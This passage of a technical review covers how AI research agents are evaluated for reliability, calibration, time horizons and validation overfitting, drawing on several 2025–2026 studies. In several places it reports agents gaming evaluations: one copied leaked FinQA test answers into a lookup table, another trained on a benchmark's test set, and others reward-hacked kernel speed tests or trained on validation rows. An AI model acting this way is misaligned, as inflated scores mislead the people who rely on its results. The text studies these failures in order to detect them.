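The first four measures make up consistency. Two of them compare the agent's actions across runs, one by mix and the other by order, and their scores can differ a lot. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file and calculates in one run, but opens the file, searches and calculates in the next. The pair of runs scores 1 for mix because the actions are the same, but only 0.33 for order because turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three positions. Every agent in the study scored higher for mix than for order, which suggests that agents choose similar actions each time but do not follow a stable plan.

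The researchers calculate robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under a changed condition by its ordinary success rate, and count any ratio above 1 as 1. For example, an agent with an ordinary success rate of 75% and a prompt robustness of 0.84 would succeed 63% of the time when users reword their requests.

For predictability, discrimination (also known as AUROC) is the chance that the agent was more confident in a random successful run than in a random failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference, over tasks, between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

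GPT-4o judged safety by reading the trajectories for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, because rare disasters barely lower an average. An agent that did the worst kind of damage in one task out of a hundred would have a safety score of 0.99. Including safety would also have raised the overall score of all 15 agents. The researchers prefer to treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet.

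### Two years of small gains

Overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of possible actions makes consistent behaviour easier, though they note that differences in difficulty or protocol could also explain the gap between the benchmarks. If their explanation is right, consistent behaviour should be harder still in open-ended research, which restricts the agent's actions even less than GAIA does. Two benchmarks are too few to establish this, and one of them has only 26 tasks.

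Calibration improved most clearly, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers helped most models no more than setting aside random ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The user of a well-calibrated agent with poor discrimination knows roughly how often it fails, but gets no warning in the runs that go wrong.

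Outcome consistency remained weak. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. The first version of the study scored a task as zero unless all five runs agreed. The researchers have since corrected the formula, so the first version's range of 30% to 75% is not comparable with the current 0.55 to 0.87. The correction for small numbers of runs lowers the current range to about 0.44 to 0.84.

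Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, is another source of error. The team set it to zero where possible, leaving only variation from sources such as rounding in parallel computations. Agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, so they may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the experiment. The reasoning models ran at their default temperatures because users could not change the setting. Temperature may therefore partly explain any difference in consistency between these models and the others.

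Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and format changes, but these scores are less impressive because few faults reached the agents. The models differed more clearly when tasks were paraphrased. Most of the newest models handled paraphrasing well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. A misread question on GAIA can send an agent into a different web search, while a customer-service agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from.

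### Is reliability independent of accuracy?

Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, overall reliability has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy. This link comes mainly from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but these figures do not support strong independence.

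The Brier score explains much of this. An agent that claims 100% confidence after every run gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its "predictability" rises with its accuracy even if it has learned nothing about its own failures. This link comes from overconfidence. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 17% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.43, but would have scored 0.86 if it had stated 17% confidence after every run. Three of the best agents, with accuracies of 79% or 80%, score 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored slightly higher, about 0.83 or 0.84, by stating their average success rate every time.

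Accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be. Outcome consistency is an average of squares, which is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with an overall accuracy of *a* scores at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. As expected, the agent with the lowest outcome consistency on the dashboard, 0.55, has 50% accuracy, while the least accurate agent scores 0.80 and the four most accurate score between 0.81 and 0.87.

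Agents with similar accuracy can differ in reliability. Three agents with accuracies between 50% and 53% have outcome consistency scores of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy in progress also depends on the scale. From the least to the most reliable agent, accuracy rises from 17% to 75%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this gap arises because robustness is high for every agent and can add at most 0.05 to the difference in the overall score. In relative terms the lag is much smaller, since the share of failed runs falls by 70% between these two agents and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 58%.

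### When accuracy is nearly perfect

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that developers could simply work on accuracy and let reliability follow, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. The minimum of 0.96 at 99% accuracy gives this objection some support. The researchers accept it for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones that agents have mastered.

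In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that, for autonomous work where mistakes have serious consequences, unpredictable failures stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They present this as a judgement and do not derive it. They expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, so they reject a straight-line projection of their results, which they say would reach perfect reliability in three years.

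Benchmarks of the usual size are too small to confirm that an agent has crossed the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, researchers need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For 99.999%, they need about 300,000. The Princeton study has 955 runs per agent under ordinary conditions, and these are repeats of only 191 tasks.

CORE-Bench is closer to the situation the objection describes. Its tasks ask an agent to rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty tasks and closed shortcuts to produce a version with 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them and several others solved 38, so accuracy no longer separated the leaders. They then ran five agents another five times each and applied the Princeton measures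 of consistency and predictability.

The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in the number of tokens (units of text) they used. The objection is partly right, because the link between accuracy and consistent results is close to a mathematical necessity. An agent with 93% accuracy cannot score below 0.74 on outcome consistency.

It fails for predictability. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. They were less confident when more of their commands had produced errors, although the number of such commands was unrelated to success. At this success rate, an agent that always stated 32% would have a Brier score of 0.56 (higher is better here), while one that always claimed certainty would score 0.93. The evidence that the agents can't tell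 success from failure is weaker than the evidence that they are underconfident, because each agent's 195 runs include only about 14 failures. Princeton found the opposite error on τ-bench, where the agents were severely overconfident, so a developer can't assume that calibration measured on one benchmark will carry over to another.

CORE-Bench results also show why using only one scaffold per benchmark seriously limits the Princeton study. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 94.9% of the tasks with Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, another scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% with each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

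Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. The disagreement between scaffolds is weak evidence for this on its own, because each scaffold ran each task only once. If their failures were unrelated, two scaffolds with seven failures each would disagree on about 11.5 tasks. The trajectories are more convincing evidence, because CORE-Agent's failures were mostly wrong calculations, while OpenCode's were mostly timeouts, software it could not install, and tasks it gave up on.

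Several other differences remained after accuracy had reached its ceiling. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high effort for about 60% less money. On 19 further tasks, mainly from engineering and physics, 12 agents scored between 84% and 100%, though each task counts for more than five percentage points. The team also asked five people to reproduce 20 papers with and without an agent. Working with the agent cut the time by about half, and a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the work was finished.

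### Research tasks that most runs fail

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can repeat finished research, while *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether agents can improve on existing methods. It uses five machine-learning papers that won recognition at conferences in 2025. It keeps the data, baseline methods and evaluation code, but removes the method each paper proposed. The agent has to devise its own method and beat the baselines. The original paper's result serves as the human reference.

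An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run, on a task about explaining the predictions of models that analyse time series, also beat the human reference. The agent's other two attempts at the same task did not beat the baselines. Someone who saw only one of these three runs could have credited the agent with research at the level of a leading conference or dismissed it, depending on the run.

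The Princeton formula for outcome consistency gives this agent a score of 0.82, close to the best agents on the dashboard, because it failed four of the five tasks every time. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%.

Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute the failures to impatience, poor management of time and parallel experiments, overconfidence in weak ideas, and limits on how much text a model can process at once. They saw a similar gap between best and typical runs with Claude Code on Opus 4.5 and Codex on GPT-5.2. All three models date from 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about newer ones. The benchmark can grade new methods only because each task comes with a numerical score to improve. There would be no such score for deciding which question is worth asking.

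### How success falls with the length of a task

Performance in ResearchGym levelled off after about nine hours, although tasks could run for up to 24. If every step of a run has the same chance *r* of being correct, and one wrong step ruins the result, an agent completes a task of *H* steps with probability *r*^*H*. With *r* = 0.95, that probability is 60% for ten steps and 8% for fifty.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tests this formula on 10,664 runs of nine models. The tasks are artificial, such as keeping account balances or following a hidden chain in which each tool call reveals the next link. The formula fitted better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, but success on the hidden chain fell faster than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains but only 13% of sixteen-step chains, where the formula implies 76%. DeepSeek-V3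 fell from 67% to 27%, where the formula implies 45%. All the reported rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each, but chance alone is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-72B's drop. Accuracy per step also fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, so assuming a constant *r* is too optimistic.

The paper tries to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text the agent has to process. When the agent could see less of the history, its success rate fell more steeply as tasks got longer. Cutting the history to save money may therefore reduce reliability.

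Its projections for real benchmarks are unusable. They give 42% success for an eight-step GAIA task, but the paper's average of 0.61 per step implies 2%. Most of the models are small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the experiment is better evidence of how success declines than of how current agents perform.

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing the length of real tasks, because agents divide the same work differently. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates as it tests new models, instead measures length by the time a task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts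 50% success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80%. Both horizons are measured in human time, and the agent usually works several times faster.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

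Estimated horizons have since reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. Claude Opus 4.6 was first reported at about 14.5 hours, but METR's data put it at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and some successes on the longest tasks turned out to be cheating. METR lists no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and its report on the later GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80% figure. METR describes the trends of the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant as models have improved.

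METR does not publish a 99% horizon because this would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The table shows how short the tasks would have to be for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The middle column assumes that fatal errors occur at a constant rate. The right-hand column assumes a curve of the kind METR fits, with the 80% horizon set at one fifth of the 50% horizon, a ratio invented for this example.

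| Required success rate | Constant rate of fatal errors | METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 14 seconds |

The bottom rows extend both curves far beyond any data and may be wrong by a large factor. But they show that an agent can have a long 50% horizon and still fall far short of the 99.9% that Rabanser and colleagues demand for high-stakes autonomous work.

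METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, because they are self-contained and a program can grade them. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

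## Experiments that compare validation scores with hidden test scores

An agent that builds predictive models scores its own work on validation data many times before it is graded. To measure how misleading those scores are, researchers compare them with test scores that the agent never sees. Several of these experiments use MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions, because the agent has to compute its own validation scores and only the grading code has access to the test labels.

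### How an agent searches for a medal

Chan and colleagues chose the 75 competitions from 586 that they screened by hand. They rated 22 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. They judged that another 15 would take more than ten hours. Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret after a competition ends. In those cases the team held out part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set.

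The medal thresholds follow Kaggle's rules. A team earns at least a bronze medal by finishing in the top 40% of a competition with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 of one with 250 to 999 teams, or the top 10% of one with 1,000 or more. Many competitions have a public and a private leaderboard, and Chan and colleagues use the private one because human competitors sometimes overfit to the public one. Whether an agent earns a medal depends on how it ranks against people who often had older tools, and near a threshold a tiny difference in score can change the result.

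The best scaffold in the original tests was AIDE, which searches through a tree of complete scripts. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a simplified version with three operations. "Draft" writes a new script, "debug" repairs one that crashed, and "improve" changes one that works. After each script runs, a language model extracts the validation score from the output. The agent picks the highest-scoring script to change next, and usually chooses its final submission by score too. The scores also influence what the model proposes, because the prompt contains the earlier scripts and their results.

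In 2024, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview earned medals in 16.9% of attempts. With GPT-4o it earned them in 8.7%, and raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours increased that only to 11.8%. The best agents in 2026 earn medals in more than 70% of runs on a subset of 30 competitions.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separate the search policy, which picks the script to work on, from the operators, which change it. By varying both, they raised the medal rate on the 22 easier competitions from 39.6% to 47.7%. But when the operators were fixed, elaborate search policies did no better than the greedy rule of always extending the best script. *FML-bench* (2026) reports a similar result on 18 research tasks, where a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. One possible reason is that simple and elaborate policies rely on the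 same validation score, so neither can reliably identify the better script when that score is wrong.

### Choosing by the test score

Toledo and colleagues tested how much poor choices of final submission lowered the agents' medal rate. When an "oracle" chose the submission by test score instead of validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team at Meta. The agents had therefore already written better solutions than the ones they submitted. The agent in the factory example made the same mistake when it dropped a model with a true accuracy of 81% and submitted one with 80%.

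No real agent can choose by its test scores. Outside a benchmark, the test data are often cases that have not happened yet, such as next month's breakdowns. If an agent could see its test scores and use them to choose, they would serve as validation scores, and someone would need new data to check the result.

A method that cannot see the hidden test scores also could not gain all of the 9 to 13 points, because part of the oracle's gain is luck. With the 100 equally good models in the earlier selection example, the oracle would gain about three points without finding a better model. On the other hand, the experiment changed only the final choice. False scores also misdirect the agent's search, and the oracle cannot choose a better solution that the agent never wrote. The result suggests that final selection matters, but it is not a good estimate of what a better procedure would gain.

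### Where false scores come from

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the gap between validation and test scores partly to agents that report their own scores. Such an agent can raise its score by changing how it measures a model instead of improving the model. They also blame the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final model. Noise also contributes, because code can have bugs, the program that extracts the score can misread the output, and a worse model can win by being scored on easier rows if each script makes its own random split.

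The worked example comes from a competition about Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The task is to predict whether the first answer won, the second won, or the two tied. The metric is log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A model that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10, and a model that always gives the correct outcome a probability of 1 scores 0.

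The agent's script reported a log loss of 0.0. It had stored the outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_b", but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 for any predictions, without an error message. The model was unremarkable, but no later script could beat its score, since log loss cannot fall below zero. An agent that ranks scripts by the scores they report would keep this one as its best until time ran out.

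### Taking the score out of the agent's hands

For their own agent, AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues moved the scoring from the agent to the software that runs the search. Before the search begins, they split the labelled data once, at random, into three parts. The agent trains on 80%. This software scores each solution on another 10%, in a separate container, and returns only the score to the agent. After the search ends, it uses the last 10% to choose the final submission. The split is the same for every solution in every run, and the benchmark's test set is separate from all three parts.

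The experiment used the subset of 30 competitions and ran Gemini 3.0 Pro with eight parallel workers for up to 72 hours per run. The results include medals and percentile rank, which is (*N* − *R*)/(*N* − 1) × 100 for an agent in place *R* among *N* entries, so first place scores 100. In the comparison version, the agent made its own splits and reported its own scores.

| Time | Percentile rank, hidden fixed scoring | Percentile rank, self-reported scores | Medal rate, hidden fixed scoring | Medal rate, self-reported scores |
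|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 57.8% | 46.5% |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 61.1% | 47.5% |

The new procedure was better by 15.0 percentile points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, even though the agent could not train on a fifth of its data. If the runs are independent, these differences are 2.7 and 3.6 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's text gives smaller gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points. The number of runs also seems to have differed, since the medal rates fit 90 runs with the new procedure and 101 without it. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the conclusion.

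Hambardzumyan and colleagues' figures for performance under self-reported scores show no clear benefit or harm from extending the search from 24 to 72 hours. The percentile rank fell by half a point, far less than its standard error of about four, and the medal rate rose by one point. This is a weaker result than their claim that performance peaks early and then gets worse.

With hidden fixed scoring, an oracle would still have gained about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. To see whether this remaining gap came from overfitting, the team also used the search data to make the final choice. If the agent had been overfitting to those data, its test results should have declined as the search went on. They kept improving, and choosing by the untouched 10% was only marginally better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent measurement caused the decline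 in earlier studies, and that the agents had not memorised their validation data.

The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and moved the scoring out of the agent's reach all at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the fixed split alone. The search was also fairly short. The team estimates that an agent with a single GPU produces one to 20 solutions a day on demanding tasks. At that rate, eight workers would produce 24 to 480 solutions in three days, and choosing the best of so few inflates its validation score only modestly unless the validation set is small. The team expects that overfitting may become a problem when agents have more computing power.

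Hiding labels also fails when the labels are on the internet. The team ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. They then read all the solution code and found clean methods in only six of the 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. On another task, it trained on published data that turned out to be the benchmark's test set. In such cases the validation and test scores can agree perfectly, so comparing them does not reveal that the test data leaked.

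### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues asked why agents that reuse validation data overfit less than worst-case theory allows. They suspect the reason is that good strategies can be described briefly. Even after an agent has looked at many scores, its strategy might consist of a type of model, an optimiser, a batch size and a few other familiar choices. A description that short can contain little information about individual validation rows.

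The experiment used Claude Opus agents in three roles. An explorer improves a model in the usual loop of training and validation, for up to several hundred rounds. Each time the explorer sets a new record, a compressor reads the history and writes a summary of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a sentence or two). A reproducer then gets the summary and the training data, but not the explorer's code, its history or the validation data. If the reproducer's model scores as well as the explorer's, the explorer's success cannot depend on much information about particular validation rows.

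The mathematics counts the possible messages. If a message has at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of |*V*|, and the validation set has *n* rows, then with probability 1 − *δ* the reproducer's validation score lies within

√(((*B* + 1) ln |*V*| + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*n*))

of its true value. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, this gives 6.2 percentage points with 50,000 rows and 19.6 with 5,000. The second figure is too wide to be useful. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. It also covers only the reproducer's model, so the case for the explorer's model depends on the experiment.

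The eight datasets included census records, images, film reviews and text for training a language model. With 32-token summaries, reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records. With an empty message, they only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information. In one language-model run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices. Results remained good with a 16-token summary but fell sharply with eight tokens, when the batch size and other settings no longer fitted in the summary.

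"Matched" allows a relative shortfall of 5%, which is generous. A model with a true accuracy of 80% and a reported accuracy of 83.2%, as in the selection example, would pass. The direct comparison with held-back data is stronger evidence, and there validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets. With the one-bit feedback of the paper's Ladder variant, the explorer did as well as with full scores or slightly better. In that version, validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks, and every difference was within the 95% limits given by a sharper form of the Ladder bound.

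These small gaps are less surprising given the size of the validation sets, each of which had at least 5,000 rows where the team counted them. With 5,000 rows, the best of 100 independent models with a true accuracy of 80% would score only about 1.4 points above its true accuracy. The finding is more informative about adaptive search, where a deliberate attack on yes-or-no labels could inflate the validation score by about six points with 400 submissions. The gaps for ordinary agents were far smaller.

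Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their explanation fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation rows and telling them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers began to train on validation rows. For 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell short of the explorer on all 38 and on six of the other 64.

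This makes compression a promising test for overfitting, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. But the cheating was blatant, and the test may be less accurate in subtler cases. If five of 100 records were overfitted, a test with these rates would flag all five, along with about nine that were not overfitted.

### Two explanations for the same result

Both teams found little overfitting when software outside the agent's control computed the scores on a fixed set of hidden rows, but they found inflated scores when agents could access the evaluation itself. These findings support keeping the validation labels and scoring code away from the agent.

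Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the good results to consistent measurement, while Bertran and colleagues attribute them to the simplicity of the strategies. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right, because Bertran and colleagues also used hidden rows and outside scoring in their main runs, and their overfitting runs changed the instructions and the access to data at the same time. A more decisive experiment would let agents report their own scores under ordinary instructions, and then test whether the winning strategies still fit into 32 tokens.

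The papers disagree most clearly about whether reusing a validation set causes overfitting. To explain the gap, Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that using one validation set for both search and final choice inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting in several hundred rounds, and AIRA2's own comparison found hardly any. For searches of these lengths, keeping the scoring fixed and hidden seems to matter much more than using a separate set for the final choice. When data are scarce, a developer may do better to train on the 10% that would have been held out for that choice.

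The oracle's 9 to 13 points and the gap of at most 1.9 points are in different units, so they don't necessarily conflict. The oracle figure is a share of runs that earned medals. On a crowded leaderboard, a fraction of a point in accuracy can separate hundreds of competitors, so a small error in choosing between solutions can lose many medals. The competitions' validation sets also vary greatly in size, and agents in the earlier study scored themselves.

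Most of the datasets are also standard ones, and the language models' training data included information about them. A few tokens can name a familiar method, but a new method for an unfamiliar problem might need a longer description. Compression also cannot reveal a bad split. In the factory example, a reproducer would receive the same training data, including the copies of 320 validation rows. It would reach the same inflated score of 84% from a summary of a few words, so the score would pass the check.

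### Agents selected on hidden scores

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another agent's code. The rewritten agent works on a set of research tasks and sees a public score for each attempt. The system then grades the agent's final solutions on private data and keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade goes up. In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE_human, the company's own production agent.

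Across three such runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A system that relied on the public score could have accepted them. But some of the differences in private score were within the noise, so some of these rewrites may not have been worse.

The private grade was hidden from the agent that did the tasks, but the outer loop used it to choose among rewritten versions of the agent. It is therefore a validation score for those versions, and selecting them by it can inflate it. Four benchmarks that were not used in the selection served as the test. In the table, AIDE_0 is the starting agent, and AIDE_47 and AIDE_85 are the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85. Higher scores are better throughout, and the second number in each cell is the standard error.

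| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-bench, 22 tasks (percentile) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | FML-bench (% improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE_0 | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE_47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE_85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE_human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

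The gains over the starting agent carried over to ALE-Bench, MLE-bench, FML-bench and weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The evidence that AIDE_85 is better than AIDE_human is weaker. AIDE_85 was clearly ahead on ALE-Bench, but AIDE_human scored no better than the starting agent there. Its lead was about one standard error on MLE-bench and negligible on FML-bench, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task. The later steps also transferred less well than the early ones. AIDE_85 had a higher private grade than AIDE_47 but was clearly better only on ALE-Bench.

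Two of the changes in AIDE_85 show why a rise in the grade needs checking. One was a rule against lucky scores, which penalised each solution for its distance from the median of the top candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution was chosen, because the penalty left the order of the candidates unchanged. The other change patched a grading script that crashed on every test case if one case failed. The team presents this as a repair, which it probably was, but it also means that the agent's code could affect its own private grading, and that some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repaired script.

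The team also measured reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without making the improvement it is supposed to represent. Agents wrote faster versions of small GPU programs called kernels and saw how fast each ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernels to train three kinds of model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there. The rate was 55% for AIDE_0, 39% for AIDE_47, 32% for AIDE_85 and 39% for AIDE_human.

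These percentages come from 38 combinations of kernel and model, so the fall from 55% to 32% means a drop from 21 cases to 12. That drop is about twice its standard error if the cases are independent. AIDE_85 and AIDE_human differ by only three cases. The measure also does not capture intent. A kernel that happens to suit the test input counts as a hack even if it was written honestly, and a kernel with no speedup counts as clean. AIDE_85's prompts include a reminder that a private test will follow and a request for robust solutions, which may explain some of the improvement, but the researchers did not establish which rewrites caused it.

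### What a sound split leaves open

A high validation score is good evidence that the model will do about as well on new data from the same source if no rows leak, the agent cannot tamper with the scoring, and the validation set is large relative to the amount of searching. The guarantees from probability theory also assume that the new data come from the same source. A random split ensures that the two parts resemble each other, but it cannot show that either resembles the population in the research question. If the factory buys machines from a new supplier, a model trained on the old ones may fail, and no split of the old data would have revealed this.

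The score also depends on the choice of metric. If 2% of machines break down in a month, a model that always predicts no breakdown is 98% accurate but useless. The kernel experiment has the same weakness, since speed in isolation was easy to measure but training speed mattered. The choice of metric can also change how research agents rank. After 24 hours, a version of AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 had a higher average percentile rank than CobraAgent (81.5 against 72.7), but CobraAgent earned medals in a larger share of its runs (78.9% against 72.2%).

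A scientific claim needs more evidence than a good prediction. In one of its six clean successes on AIRS-Bench, AIRA2 predicted the spatial extent of molecules' electrons with an average error of 0.023, against a previous best of 0.033. It combined several neural networks with a simple model that used physical quantities such as rotational constants. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe such techniques as typical of Kaggle competitions rather than as fundamental advances. The lower error shows that the combination works on this dataset. To claim that the physical quantities caused the improvement, someone would have to remove them, retrain the networks and compare the results. A reader would also need to know how many other combinations the agent had tried, which a paper written by an agent may leave out.

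## Annotated records of failed runs: when errors begin and when they show

A hidden test score can show that the factory agent failed, but someone has to read the trajectory to trace the failure back to step 6. Zhao and colleagues did this for 1,184 failed runs of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks, and published the results in July 2026.

The runs came from seven language models in three scaffolds. Trying all 240 tasks with each of the 21 combinations would give 5,040 runs, but 1,197 of these ended abnormally or never finished. To compare the systems fairly, the team kept only the 89 tasks for which it had runs from all 21 combinations. It then excluded 75 more runs, leaving 1,794, of which 610 succeeded. About 71% of the runs came from an earlier public collection called CodeTracer.

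Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two people then read the whole trajectory, checked the evidence and set the final labels, settling disagreements by discussion.

### Three timestamps

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the step that, in hindsight, determined the failure. It need not be the first mistake, because the agent may have made and corrected others earlier. Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery, only actions that extended the error. The third step is where trouble first became visible, for example through an error message or a failed check.

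The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the first sign. Failed runs averaged 42 steps, about 30 of them after the decisive error.

The median window for an agent to correct its error before lock-in was only one step, although these medians are five steps apart. The difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. Suppose five runs have decisive errors at steps 3, 5, 7, 12 and 20, and lock in at steps 4, 5, 27, 12 and 30. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, but the windows are 1, 0, 20, 0 and 10 steps long, so their median is 1.

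In the real data, 39% of failed runs locked in at the same step as the decisive error, 44% had a window of at least three steps, and 20% had a window of more than ten. A developer who counted on five steps to intervene would be too late in more than half of these failed runs.

Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable after lock-in only in the sense that the agent did not recover. The window therefore measures how long the agent had a chance to correct itself. Even when the window is short, a person with the right information might have been able to save the run much later.

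The median step for the first sign, 16, covers only runs in which a sign appeared. Elsewhere the team reports that 72% of failed runs received an error signal. If that figure covers the same set of failed runs, the other 28% never showed a sign, so the median over all failed runs must be later than step 16. The delay of about ten steps between the decisive error and the first sign is again a difference between medians, here calculated over different sets of runs.

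### A directory change that failed silently

One of the team's examples shows how long an error can stay hidden. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder in which the program Git records changes. At step 2, the agent searched for the repository and tried to move into it. The move failed and left the agent in its starting folder, but the command printed nothing, just as it would have after a successful move, so the agent assumed it was in the repository.

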